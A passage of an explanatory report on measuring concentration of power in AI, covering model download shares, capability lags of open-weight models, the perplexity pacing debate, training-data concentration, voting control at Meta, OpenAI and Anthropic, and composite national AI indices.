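It is just as hard to decide which developer should get credit for a download. The most popular account in the recent data, with 16.4 per cent of downloads, is lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Three such intermediaries together have over 22 per cent of recent downloads. If whoever uploaded the file gets the credit, the HHI by developer is between about 460 and 570. If the original developer gets it instead, the HHI could rise or fall. For example, if everything lmstudio-community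 uploaded came from DeepSeek, adding its share to DeepSeek's 9.6 per cent would raise the HHI by about 315 points. If the models came from many small developers, the HHI would fall. Longpre and colleagues consider both rules valid and use each for different analyses.

The newsletter Interconnects AI calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated", because many more companies compete there than among closed models, where it counts four substantial providers. An HHI near 500 doesn't fit that description, probably because Hugging Face's totals include image generators, speech recognition and thousands of artistic add-ons, whereas the newsletter seems to mean leading language models. A download HHI for the whole site would cover too broad a market to support a claim about the most capable open models.

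Downloads are also a weak proxy for use. A downloaded copy may sit unused on a student's laptop or serve millions of people through a company that runs open models for its customers. Download counts also exclude closed models, so OpenAI's 3.6 per cent share of all-time downloads covers models it released openly, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but not those that run ChatGPT.

### How far ahead the best model is

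Analysts often express a lead in capability as a time lag. They take the trailing model's score on some test, find the day a leading model first reached that score, and count the days since.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail the leading models, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337, a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

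The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access, 64 days behind on 4 November, when the weights became public, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so a single reading can make the followers look unusually close or unusually far behind, depending on how recent the last such release was. Averages over several months are more reliable.

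| Test | Published | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index | December 2026 | 93 days, 31 points |

The first four rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and its data pages. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap in 2026 to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

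The lag of open models also depends on whether the benchmark is public or private. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts them 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune models to public benchmarks, and questions from those benchmarks can leak into training data. If developers of open models benefit more from this, public benchmarks understate the lead of closed models.

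The lead among the top developers can change within weeks. Willison reports that on 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis product. Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The narrow range suggests those models were nearly level. Raschka cautions that the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions and prefers the Progress Index for comparisons over time.

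A gap between models can also stay the same in months while growing in points. By Raschka's figures, the leading closed models took 84 days to get from about 323 points to about 337, and at most 93 days to get from there to 368. A month's lag therefore equalled roughly 5 points in the summer and 10 in the autumn. If progress keeps speeding up, followers who stay three months behind will fall further behind in capability.

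### Equal shares beside a large lead

Suppose five developers each have 20 per cent of usage, so the HHI is 2,000 and the effective number is 5. One of them then trains a model that its rivals will need six months to match. If it sells access to only a few customers, or charges so much that few others switch, all the shares stay at 20 per cent and the HHI stays at 2,000. The index therefore doesn't reflect a change that matters a great deal to anyone who fears that a single group will hold the strongest system.

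Putting the capability scores into the HHI formula doesn't help, because they are not parts of a total and the zero point of such an index is arbitrary. Scores of 368, 337 and 323 become "shares" of 36, 33 and 31 per cent, with an effective number of 2.99. This suggests three equal rivals, however much the leader's extra 31 points are worth. It is better to publish the lead in months next to the HHI without combining the two.

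The most widely used models can lag behind others in capability. Chinese open-weight models had about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, though Epoch AI found that year that open-weight models trailed the best models by four months on average. Most of those customers apparently did not need the best model or did not think it was worth the price.

A lag also doesn't measure what the trailing model can already do, or how much harm it could cause. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

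### The dispute over perplexity

Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, so in late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that developers would not have to keep replacing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

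loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity is calculated using the same step that turns entropy into an effective number of firms.

Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress at prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's figures and proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress at prediction has held up remarkably well as a measure, while many benchmarks have become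 obsolete.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Loss therefore does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant.

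The figures from this exchange support Kaplan's objection. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, from the Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, while their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. The scores of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so it would rank above o3 by loss but below it by capability.

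The published perplexity figures also can't show which company is ahead. OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and nobody outside the company can run that test. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on, and a unit such as loss per character, because models divide text into tokens differently. An independent body could perhaps keep such a text secret and test every developer's model on it, if the developers gave it access.

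Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki had already acknowledged four difficulties, including comparison across companies and progress outside the first stage of training. They add that developers could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, because ordinary text contains that letter, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow development. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

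Because of this dispute, perplexity has only a modest role in measuring concentration. It can show how fast a single developer is improving at prediction, and the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published are valuable for that, but it can't yet replace benchmark scores as a measure of who leads.

### Concentration in datasets

Researchers have studied the concentration of data mostly through public datasets, since those are the ones they can see. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), an early example by Koch, Denton, Hanna and colleagues, examined benchmark datasets, the standard collections that researchers use to train and compare models. They used Papers With Code's records of which papers used which datasets to calculate Gini coefficients for individual research tasks from 2015 to 2020. They found that researchers within tasks were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets.

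Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses recorded in the study. This gave them considerable influence over what the field counted as progress, but it need not mean a high HHI, because twelve equal institutions with half of the total would contribute only about 210 points. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes a period when universities and companies tested fairly small models on shared data.

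The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective that includes several of Longpre's co-authors, has since traced the sources of training data. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) covers nearly 4,000 public datasets from 659 organisations in 67 countries. The Initiative found that web crawls, synthetic data and social media platforms such as YouTube had overtaken all other sources of speech and video data since 2019. The datasets had come to include more languages and countries, but measures of how evenly these were represented had not improved significantly since 2013. Concentration can therefore look very different depending on whether one counts the creators of datasets or the sources of their contents. Hundreds of organisations may publish video datasets while one company, Google, owns the platform that much of the video comes from.

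Access to public sources is also narrowing. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the same group, examined the websites behind several large text collections and found that many had started to forbid AI companies from copying their pages. Within a year, owners had fully restricted at least 28 per cent of the most important and actively maintained sources in one widely used collection. Companies that copied these sites earlier may still have text that a newcomer respecting the restrictions cannot collect, and a count of today's public datasets would not show that advantage.

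### Data that nobody outside can count

The data behind the leading models are mostly undisclosed. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. Open-weight developers also disclose less than they used to. In 2022, 79.3 per cent of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample were of models whose training data were both disclosed and available. By 2025 the figure was about 39 per cent.

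Even with full disclosure, shares of data would be hard to calculate because many companies can hold copies of the same text. If ten developers all have the same crawl of the web, one could give each of them 10 per cent of the data or 100 per cent. In the second case, the shares add up to 1,000 per cent, so the HHI has no meaning. Chips don't have this problem, since each chip can be in only one company's data centre at a time.

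The volume of data is also a poor measure of its value, since a small set of expert corrections might be worth more than billions of web pages. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks through careful selection and cleaning of its data.

Private user data raise both difficulties. A company with a popular assistant can see what people ask, which answers they reject and how they complete their work. It has no duty to publish how much of this it keeps or trains on, and its customers' privacy is a good reason not to publish the records. The number of users is an imperfect proxy for how much data a company can use, because companies differ in how much users let them keep and in what their contracts with businesses allow. These data may also become more important. Stanford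 HAI cites projections by Epoch AI that developers will exhaust the supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

Licensing deals are slightly easier to observe, because publishers and platforms often announce them. But the parties seldom reveal whether a deal is exclusive, how long it lasts or whether the buyer may keep using the data afterwards, all of which matter for concentration. Before its 2024 stock market listing, the discussion site Reddit told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. That total shows that a market exists, but it is not enough to calculate any buyer's share.

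## Measuring who makes the decisions

Even complete figures for chips, users and data would not show who decides what a developer does with them. Meta owns about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg alone has enough votes to decide any ordinary question put to its shareholders. Influence is not proportional to the share of votes held, because a vote is either won or lost. Under majority rule, a shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes always wins, while one with 49 per cent may have no influence or nearly complete control, depending on how the other votes are divided.

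### Counting swings instead of shares

A voting power index measures how often a voter's choice decides the result. The best known is the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, unaware that Lionel Penrose had had the same idea in 1946. The calculation starts with a list of every group of voters that could pass a proposal together. A member of a group has a "swing" if the proposal would fail without that member. A voter's Banzhaf index is its number of swings divided by the total for all voters.

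Suppose A has 50 per cent of the votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs more than half. Three groups can pass it:

- **A and B**, with 99 per cent. Both have a swing, since neither can win alone.
- **A and C**, with 51 per cent. Again, both have a swing.
- **A, B and C**, with 100 per cent. Only A has a swing, because B and C would be left with exactly half, while A could manage without either one of them.

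A has three swings and B and C have one each, so their Banzhaf power is 60, 20 and 20 per cent. C has as much power as B, despite having only a forty-ninth as many votes, because A needs one ally to win and either will do.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. They imagined voters joining a coalition one at a time, with the "pivotal" voter being the one who gives it a majority. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Three voters can join in six orders. A is pivotal in the four where it doesn't come first, and B and C are pivotal in one each, so their indices are 67, 17 and 17 per cent.

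| Vote shares of A, B and C | Banzhaf power | Shapley-Shubik power | HHI of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 4,806 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 60, 20, 20 | 67, 17, 17 | 4,902 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 4,906 |

Between the last two rows, one percentage point moves from B to A. The HHI rises by only 4 points, too little to notice, but A can now make decisions without an ally.

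The two power indices can disagree when one large shareholder faces many small ones. If one person has 40 per cent of the votes and 600 others have 0.1 per cent each, the large shareholder's Shapley-Shubik power is 67 per cent, but their Banzhaf power is almost 100 per cent. The Banzhaf index treats each small shareholder's vote as an independent coin toss, so about 300 would vote each way and the large shareholder would almost always decide the outcome. Real shareholders often have interests in common or take the same advice, which makes lopsided votes more likely than they would be with coin tosses. Both indices describe what the rules allow before anyone knows the voters' opinions, and neither predicts how people will vote.

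### Control at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that in April 2026 Zuckerberg controlled 99.8 per cent of Class B. This gave him 60.8 per cent of the votes with about 13.5 per cent of all the shares. His Banzhaf power is therefore 100 per cent, and every other shareholder's is zero. The HHI of the votes is about 3,700, equivalent to 2.7 equal holders, which poorly describes a company where one shareholder can outvote all the others combined.

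The other large shareholders are harder to count. The fund manager Vanguard reported holding about 186 million of Meta's Class A shares in 2024, but in March 2026 it reported none. Meta explains that some of Vanguard's subsidiaries will report their holdings separately after an internal reorganisation. Vanguard therefore dropped off a list of Meta's biggest shareholders, though it may not have sold any shares. This change makes no difference to voting power at Meta, but at a company without a majority holder, it could matter a great deal whether those subsidiaries vote together.

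Meta's board also recommended that shareholders reject two proposals at the May 2026 meeting, one about the dual-class structure and one asking for voting results by share class. Neither could pass without Zuckerberg's votes. Separate results would at least have shown what the Class A holders wanted, which is hard to see in the total because Zuckerberg casts three-fifths of the votes.

OpenAI separates ownership from control in another way. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the company in the 2025 reorganisation, but the non-profit OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Investors therefore have no voting power over appointments, whatever the size of their stakes. The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company or change to its mission. Its safety committee can halt a model's release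 even when the risk is within the thresholds that would otherwise permit it.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) still listed the Foundation's powers to appoint and remove directors in its September 2026 review. But accounts differ on whether others can also remove directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general described both powers as the Foundation's alone, whereas Not For Private Gain calls the right to remove directors non-exclusive. The California agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointments. If others share the right to remove directors, they could remove every director but not choose the replacements.

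It is also doubtful whether the Foundation and the company are separate actors. Transformer notes that their boards were virtually identical at the time of the reorganisation. The California Attorney General required the safety committee's chair and, within a year, at least one more Foundation director to stay off the company's board. Suppose the Foundation's board has eight members and six of them also run the company's board. Each member has an eighth of the voting power if counted individually, but if the six vote together, they have all of it and the other two have none.

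The arrangement at Anthropic is the most complicated of the three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October for a proposed stock market listing, describes five classes of shares:

- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It allows them to elect and remove a majority of the board.
- **Class F** is a single share for a company that the seven co-founders own. It has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
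- **Class A** is for public investors, who share the other 49.9 per cent with the co-founders' own Class A holdings.
- **Class E** gives employees a vote on certain limited matters.
- **Class N** has no vote except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google.

The Trust therefore has 100 per cent of the voting power over some decisions, and the co-founders as a group have 100 per cent over others. Neither the Class T nor the Class F share gives its holder any claim on profits, so a list of who owns how much of Anthropic's value would leave out both. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. Together these come to roughly a tenth of the company.

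The public's votes can still matter if the co-founders can't reach a majority, because the Class F share then follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. Seven co-founders voting yes or no can't tie, but if one left and the other six voted by coin toss, they would tie in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, or 31 per cent of the time. One founder's departure could therefore give public investors some real power. Class F disappears once there have been fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

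The Trust's power has also changed over time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an original design in which the trustees could elect more directors in stages, depending on time and funding. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only when Vas Narasimhan joined, as Anthropic announced at the time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If they can do so whether the Trust supports or opposes a measure, the Trust would get its way unless both groups opposed it. This is equivalent to a majority vote among three equal parties, so each would have a third of the power. This can apply only to the limited matters on which employees vote, but it would still make "the Trust controls the board" too simple a summary.

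| Decision | Voting power |
|---|---|
| Meta: ordinary shareholder votes | Zuckerberg 100% |
| OpenAI: appointing the company's directors | OpenAI Foundation 100% |
| OpenAI: releasing a model | Company 50%, safety committee 50% |
| Anthropic: electing a majority of the board | Long-Term Benefit Trust 100% |
| Anthropic: most other shareholder votes | Co-founders 100% |

### What the formulas leave out

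The equal split for releasing a model at OpenAI follows from the rule that both sides must agree. But the company decides what to build and when to propose a release, while the committee can only approve, demand changes or refuse. Whoever chooses the proposals can often get most of what they want by never proposing the alternatives. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and sees the information directors regularly receive. That access probably helps, but it does not let the chair write the plans.

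Power indices can account for a veto if it is part of the voting rule. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and the consent of all five permanent members. Each permanent member has a Shapley-Shubik power of 19.6 per cent, and each of the other ten members has 0.19 per cent. Together, the permanent members have a third of the votes but 98 per cent of the power. But the indices don't include anyone who can block a decision from outside the vote, such as a cloud company that refuses to provide the computing a plan requires.

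Voting power indices also leave out what happens after the vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees, who had no votes, threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. An index calculated the day before the dismissal would have given the board complete control over who ran the company, which was legally correct but would have wrongly predicted that the dismissal would last.

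Governments can override every vote discussed so far. California's attorney general has no shares in OpenAI and no seat on its board, but the company's reorganisation went ahead on the basis of the attorney general's promise not to object. OpenAI's non-profit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which leaves time to go to court but is not a veto. A state that licenses chip exports has more direct power, since it can stop a purchase that a company's directors have approved unanimously.

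It seems best to publish a separate power index for each decision, with a list of the people who could prevent or reverse that decision without a vote. An average across decisions would be much less useful. At Anthropic, it would combine the choice of directors with routine shareholder business and misleadingly suggest that the Trust and the co-founders each hold half the power.

### Counting states in AI governance bodies

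Analysts often measure which countries have a say in the rules for AI by counting their memberships in international initiatives. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined seven such initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD and the G20, a statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit. Of the UN's 193 members, seven belonged to all seven initiatives, 68 to some but not all, and 118 to none.

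The first of these numbers is less informative than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was open only to the G7, so no country outside that group could have belonged to all of them. China had joined the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration but still had to score below Italy, although few people would conclude that Italy has more influence over AI.

The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion, though it also depends on which initiatives the advisory body sampled. Nearly every country had adopted the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. If the advisory body had included it, the number of countries with no membership would have fallen almost to zero, even though none of them would have joined the richer countries' negotiations.

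The UN has since created two bodies with much wider participation. In August 2025, the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and not as delegates of their countries, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue is open to all member states, so on a strict count of memberships, every UN member now belongs to at least one body.

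The vote on the panel's members shows that such a count is a poor measure of influence. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Each of the 193 states has one vote, or about 0.5 per cent of the voting power, so the effective number of voters is 193, the highest possible for a vote among these states. The United States lost, although its companies own most of the world's AI chips. But the panel can only assess evidence and the Dialogue can only discuss policy, so neither can make binding decisions about what American companies build.

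Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) covers 734 AI policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations, including some by companies and non-profit groups. Only 24 are laws or binding agreements. The United States has 131 of the instruments and China has 27, but the institute found only three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, in China, the European Union and Peru. A count of instruments would therefore rank the United States far ahead of China in regulation, although it mostly reflects how many documents American institutions publish.

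Membership can still bring advantages, such as early access to drafts and a chance to object to a definition. To measure these, a researcher would need to know who proposed each clause, whose amendments survived and which governments changed their policies afterwards. Negotiators seldom publish such records in full.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Rachel Kim, Hoda Heidari and three colleagues proposed a way to measure influence more directly in 2025. Their AI Power Disparity Index would treat power as a relation between two actors, not as something that one actor possesses. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. They describe each relation in six parts, which can be illustrated with the power of OpenAI's safety committee over the company:

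- **Bases** are the resources that A can draw on. The committee has a contractual right of approval.
- **Means** are the ways A uses them, such as an order to delay a model.
- **Scope** is the part of B's behaviour that A can affect. Here it covers safety and security, but not, for example, the price of a subscription.
- **Degree** is how much A changes the probability that B acts in a certain way.
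- **Cost to A** might include the time and goodwill that the committee loses in a dispute.
- **Cost to B** might include the sales that the company loses by complying.

This scheme separates resources from influence, since a large base is useless without the means to exploit it. It is also closely connected to voting power. In the 50, 49 and 1 per cent example, if B and C vote by coin toss, A's support raises the chance that a proposal passes from zero to 75 per cent. B's or C's support raises it by 25 points when the other two vote by coin toss. Scaling these three increases to add up to 100 gives the Banzhaf indices of 60, 20 and 20. The Banzhaf index therefore measures degree when the voting rule is known.

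Degree is much harder to estimate in other cases. If a university studies a topic after a technology company offers it money, one has to guess what it would have studied otherwise. Kim and colleagues accept that their indicators would be imperfect. They give the example of counting an organisation's press releases to measure its influence on the political agenda, but an organisation that is ignored might well publish more of them.

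They suggest starting with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Counting each direction of power separately, there are 12 relations between these groups, and six entries per relation makes 72 entries. Dividing the technology sector into ten companies would raise this to 156 relations and 936 entries. The finer version would take far more work but is probably necessary, because the technology sector includes both Google and start-ups that rent Google's chips.

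Kim and colleagues would use the Delphi method to have experts from all four groups settle the details. Participants answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, repeating the process until the answers are stable. Anonymity is especially valuable here because an academic might hesitate to contradict a company that funds their laboratory. The organisers would find the first participants through their own contacts, then recruit others to correct the resulting imbalance. But stable answers can still be wrong, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert and what a balanced panel looks like.

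The 2025 paper presents the design of the index but no scores, and none seem to have been published since, so the index can't yet show whether any actor has gained or lost power. Kim and colleagues argue that the technology sector has been gaining on the other three groups, but their evidence is trends such as private investment and the spread of capable models, which are changes in the bases of power.

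They also argue against using a single number for an actor's total power. Suppose one company scores 9 out of 10 for its power over universities and 1 for its power over its own government, while another scores 5 for both. Both total 10, but the first dominates universities and obeys its government, while the second has moderate power over both. The parts of a single relation are just as hard to add, because nothing determines how many units of "means" make up for a low degree.

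This is in some tension with Kim and colleagues' reasons for wanting an index. They attribute the success of the HHI and the UN's Human Development Index to each reducing a complicated subject to one number. They also leave open combining relations into an overall profile. A minister is unlikely to read 936 entries, and a table that large would let every reader pick out the entries that suit them.

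The case against a total is still stronger, because the relations call for different responses. A government worried about companies' power over universities might pay for public computing, but that wouldn't reduce the companies' influence on legislation. A practical compromise would be to choose a few relations in advance and publish a short series for each. Kim and colleagues don't treat equality as the goal, since a government should have more power than a company over the content of laws.

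## Combining several measures into one index

Kim and colleagues' doubts about adding unlike things together are part of an old argument. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes "aggregators", who think a single score can capture something real and attract the attention of the media and therefore of policymakers. "Non-aggregators" prefer to stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The two publishers have since taken different approaches to AI. The JRC's AI Watch Index has 22 indicators and no overall score, as Puerta Pereira notes, while the OECD (2026) launched a composite index of national AI capabilities in February 2026.

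### One table with three winners

The handbook sets out ten steps for building a composite index, and an invented example shows why most of them matter. Suppose a researcher wants to rank three countries by their influence over AI, using their compute, notable models and seats on international governance bodies.

| Country | Compute (million H100-equivalents) | Notable models | Governance seats |
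|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 20 |

The handbook starts with a theoretical framework, which here would have to explain why the ability to build AI and a say in its rules belong in the same score. It also recommends checking how the indicators relate to one another. The countries rank in the same order on compute and on models, probably because training models takes compute. Weighting all three indicators equally therefore gives two-thirds of the total weight to what may be one underlying strength.

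The indicators have different units, so the researcher has to rescale them. One simple method is to express each value as a percentage of the leader's. The researcher can then take the arithmetic mean, by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results, or the geometric mean with equal weights, by multiplying the three scores together and taking the cube root.

| Country | Compute | Models | Seats | Arithmetic, equal weights | Arithmetic, 20/20/60 | Geometric, equal weights |
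|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 5 | **68.3** | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 60 | 56.7 | **58.0** | 56.5 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 100 | 46.7 | **68.0** | 31.1 |

On the same data, Country A ranks first with equal weights, C ranks first when seats have 60 per cent of the weight, and B ranks first with the geometric mean.

The weights work as exchange rates between the measures. One seat is worth 5 points on the seats scale, and half a million H100-equivalents are worth 5 points on the compute scale. With equal weights, the index therefore counts one seat the same as half a million H100-equivalents. With the 20/20/60 weights, it counts one seat the same as 1.5 million. Anyone who publishes the score has implicitly chosen an exchange rate, though few people would have a firm opinion on the right one.

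The arithmetic mean also lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another, which the handbook calls compensability. If country A lost its only seat, its equal-weighted score would fall only from 68.3 to 66.7, while its geometric mean would fall to zero. A reader who saw only the equal-weighted score would hardly notice that A no longer had any say in the rules. Because the geometric mean depends on proportional changes, A would gain much more from a second seat (from 36.8 to 46.4) than B would from a thirteenth (from 56.5 to 58.0).

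The geometric mean isn't always better, and some ways of rescaling can make it misleading. Min-max rescaling, a common alternative, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100 on each measure. In this example, A would have a zero for seats and C would have zeros for compute and models. Their geometric means would both be zero, although C has a million chips and 12 models.

Another way to limit compensation is to penalise serious failings separately from the average. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines 38 indicators of how countries govern AI, then applies a penalty to the final score if a government uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. A country can't simply offset such systems with good policies elsewhere, though the size of the penalty is a judgement.

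Missing data can matter as much as the weights. Suppose C keeps its compute secret, and the researcher fills the gap with the median of the other two countries, 7.5 million. C's compute score rises from 10 to 75 and its equal-weighted total from 46.7 to 68.3, moving it from last place to a tie for first. Filling gaps this way can reward secrecy, which is common in AI.

The handbook therefore recommends testing how far the results depend on such choices. Often the most useful result to publish is the weight at which the ranking changes. If compute and models split the weight not given to seats, A ranks first when seats have less than 45 per cent of the weight, B when they have between 45 and about 47 per cent, and C when they have more. A reader who thinks seats deserve a quarter of the weight can be confident that A ranks first, at least with the arithmetic mean.

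### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries, and users can change the weights. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an edition with 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. The tool applies min-max rescaling to each indicator, takes a weighted arithmetic mean within each pillar, and then a weighted arithmetic mean of the pillars.

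| Pillar | Default weight (0–10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% |

Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the medians. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. This is a sensible precaution, but readers can't tell from a weight of 2 whether the team considered a subject unimportant or just hard to measure.

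The most an indicator can add to the total score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. Having a national AI strategy is a yes-or-no indicator that makes up 38.5 per cent of the policy pillar, so publishing a strategy can add 4.4 points out of 100. That is more than the 3.7 points a country would gain by going from the fewest notable models to as many as the United States, which has the most. Going from the least supercomputing capacity to the most would add 4.6 points.

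Equal weights don't avoid this problem. According to Puerta Pereira, the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, has three pillars and uses equal weights at every level. But a national AI strategy is the only indicator in one of its pillar's four dimensions, so it determines a twelfth of the final score. AI research papers share their dimension with four other indicators and determine only a forty-fifth.

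In Stanford's 2024 edition, which used data for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. Only 9 points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. India was fourth with 25.54, but without its 4.4 points for a national strategy, it would have been sixth. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can significantly change the order below the top places.

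The American lead is harder to overturn by changing the weights, because the United States came first in all three of the tool's sub-indices (innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement). But putting all the weight on education would rank the United Kingdom first, and counting only patents would put China well ahead. Adjusting for population puts Luxembourg first with a score of 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

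The latest edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), was released in November 2025. It extends the data to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's Global AI rankings* reports seven pillars. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the top five scores: the United States 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59, South Korea 17.24 and the United Kingdom 16.64. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

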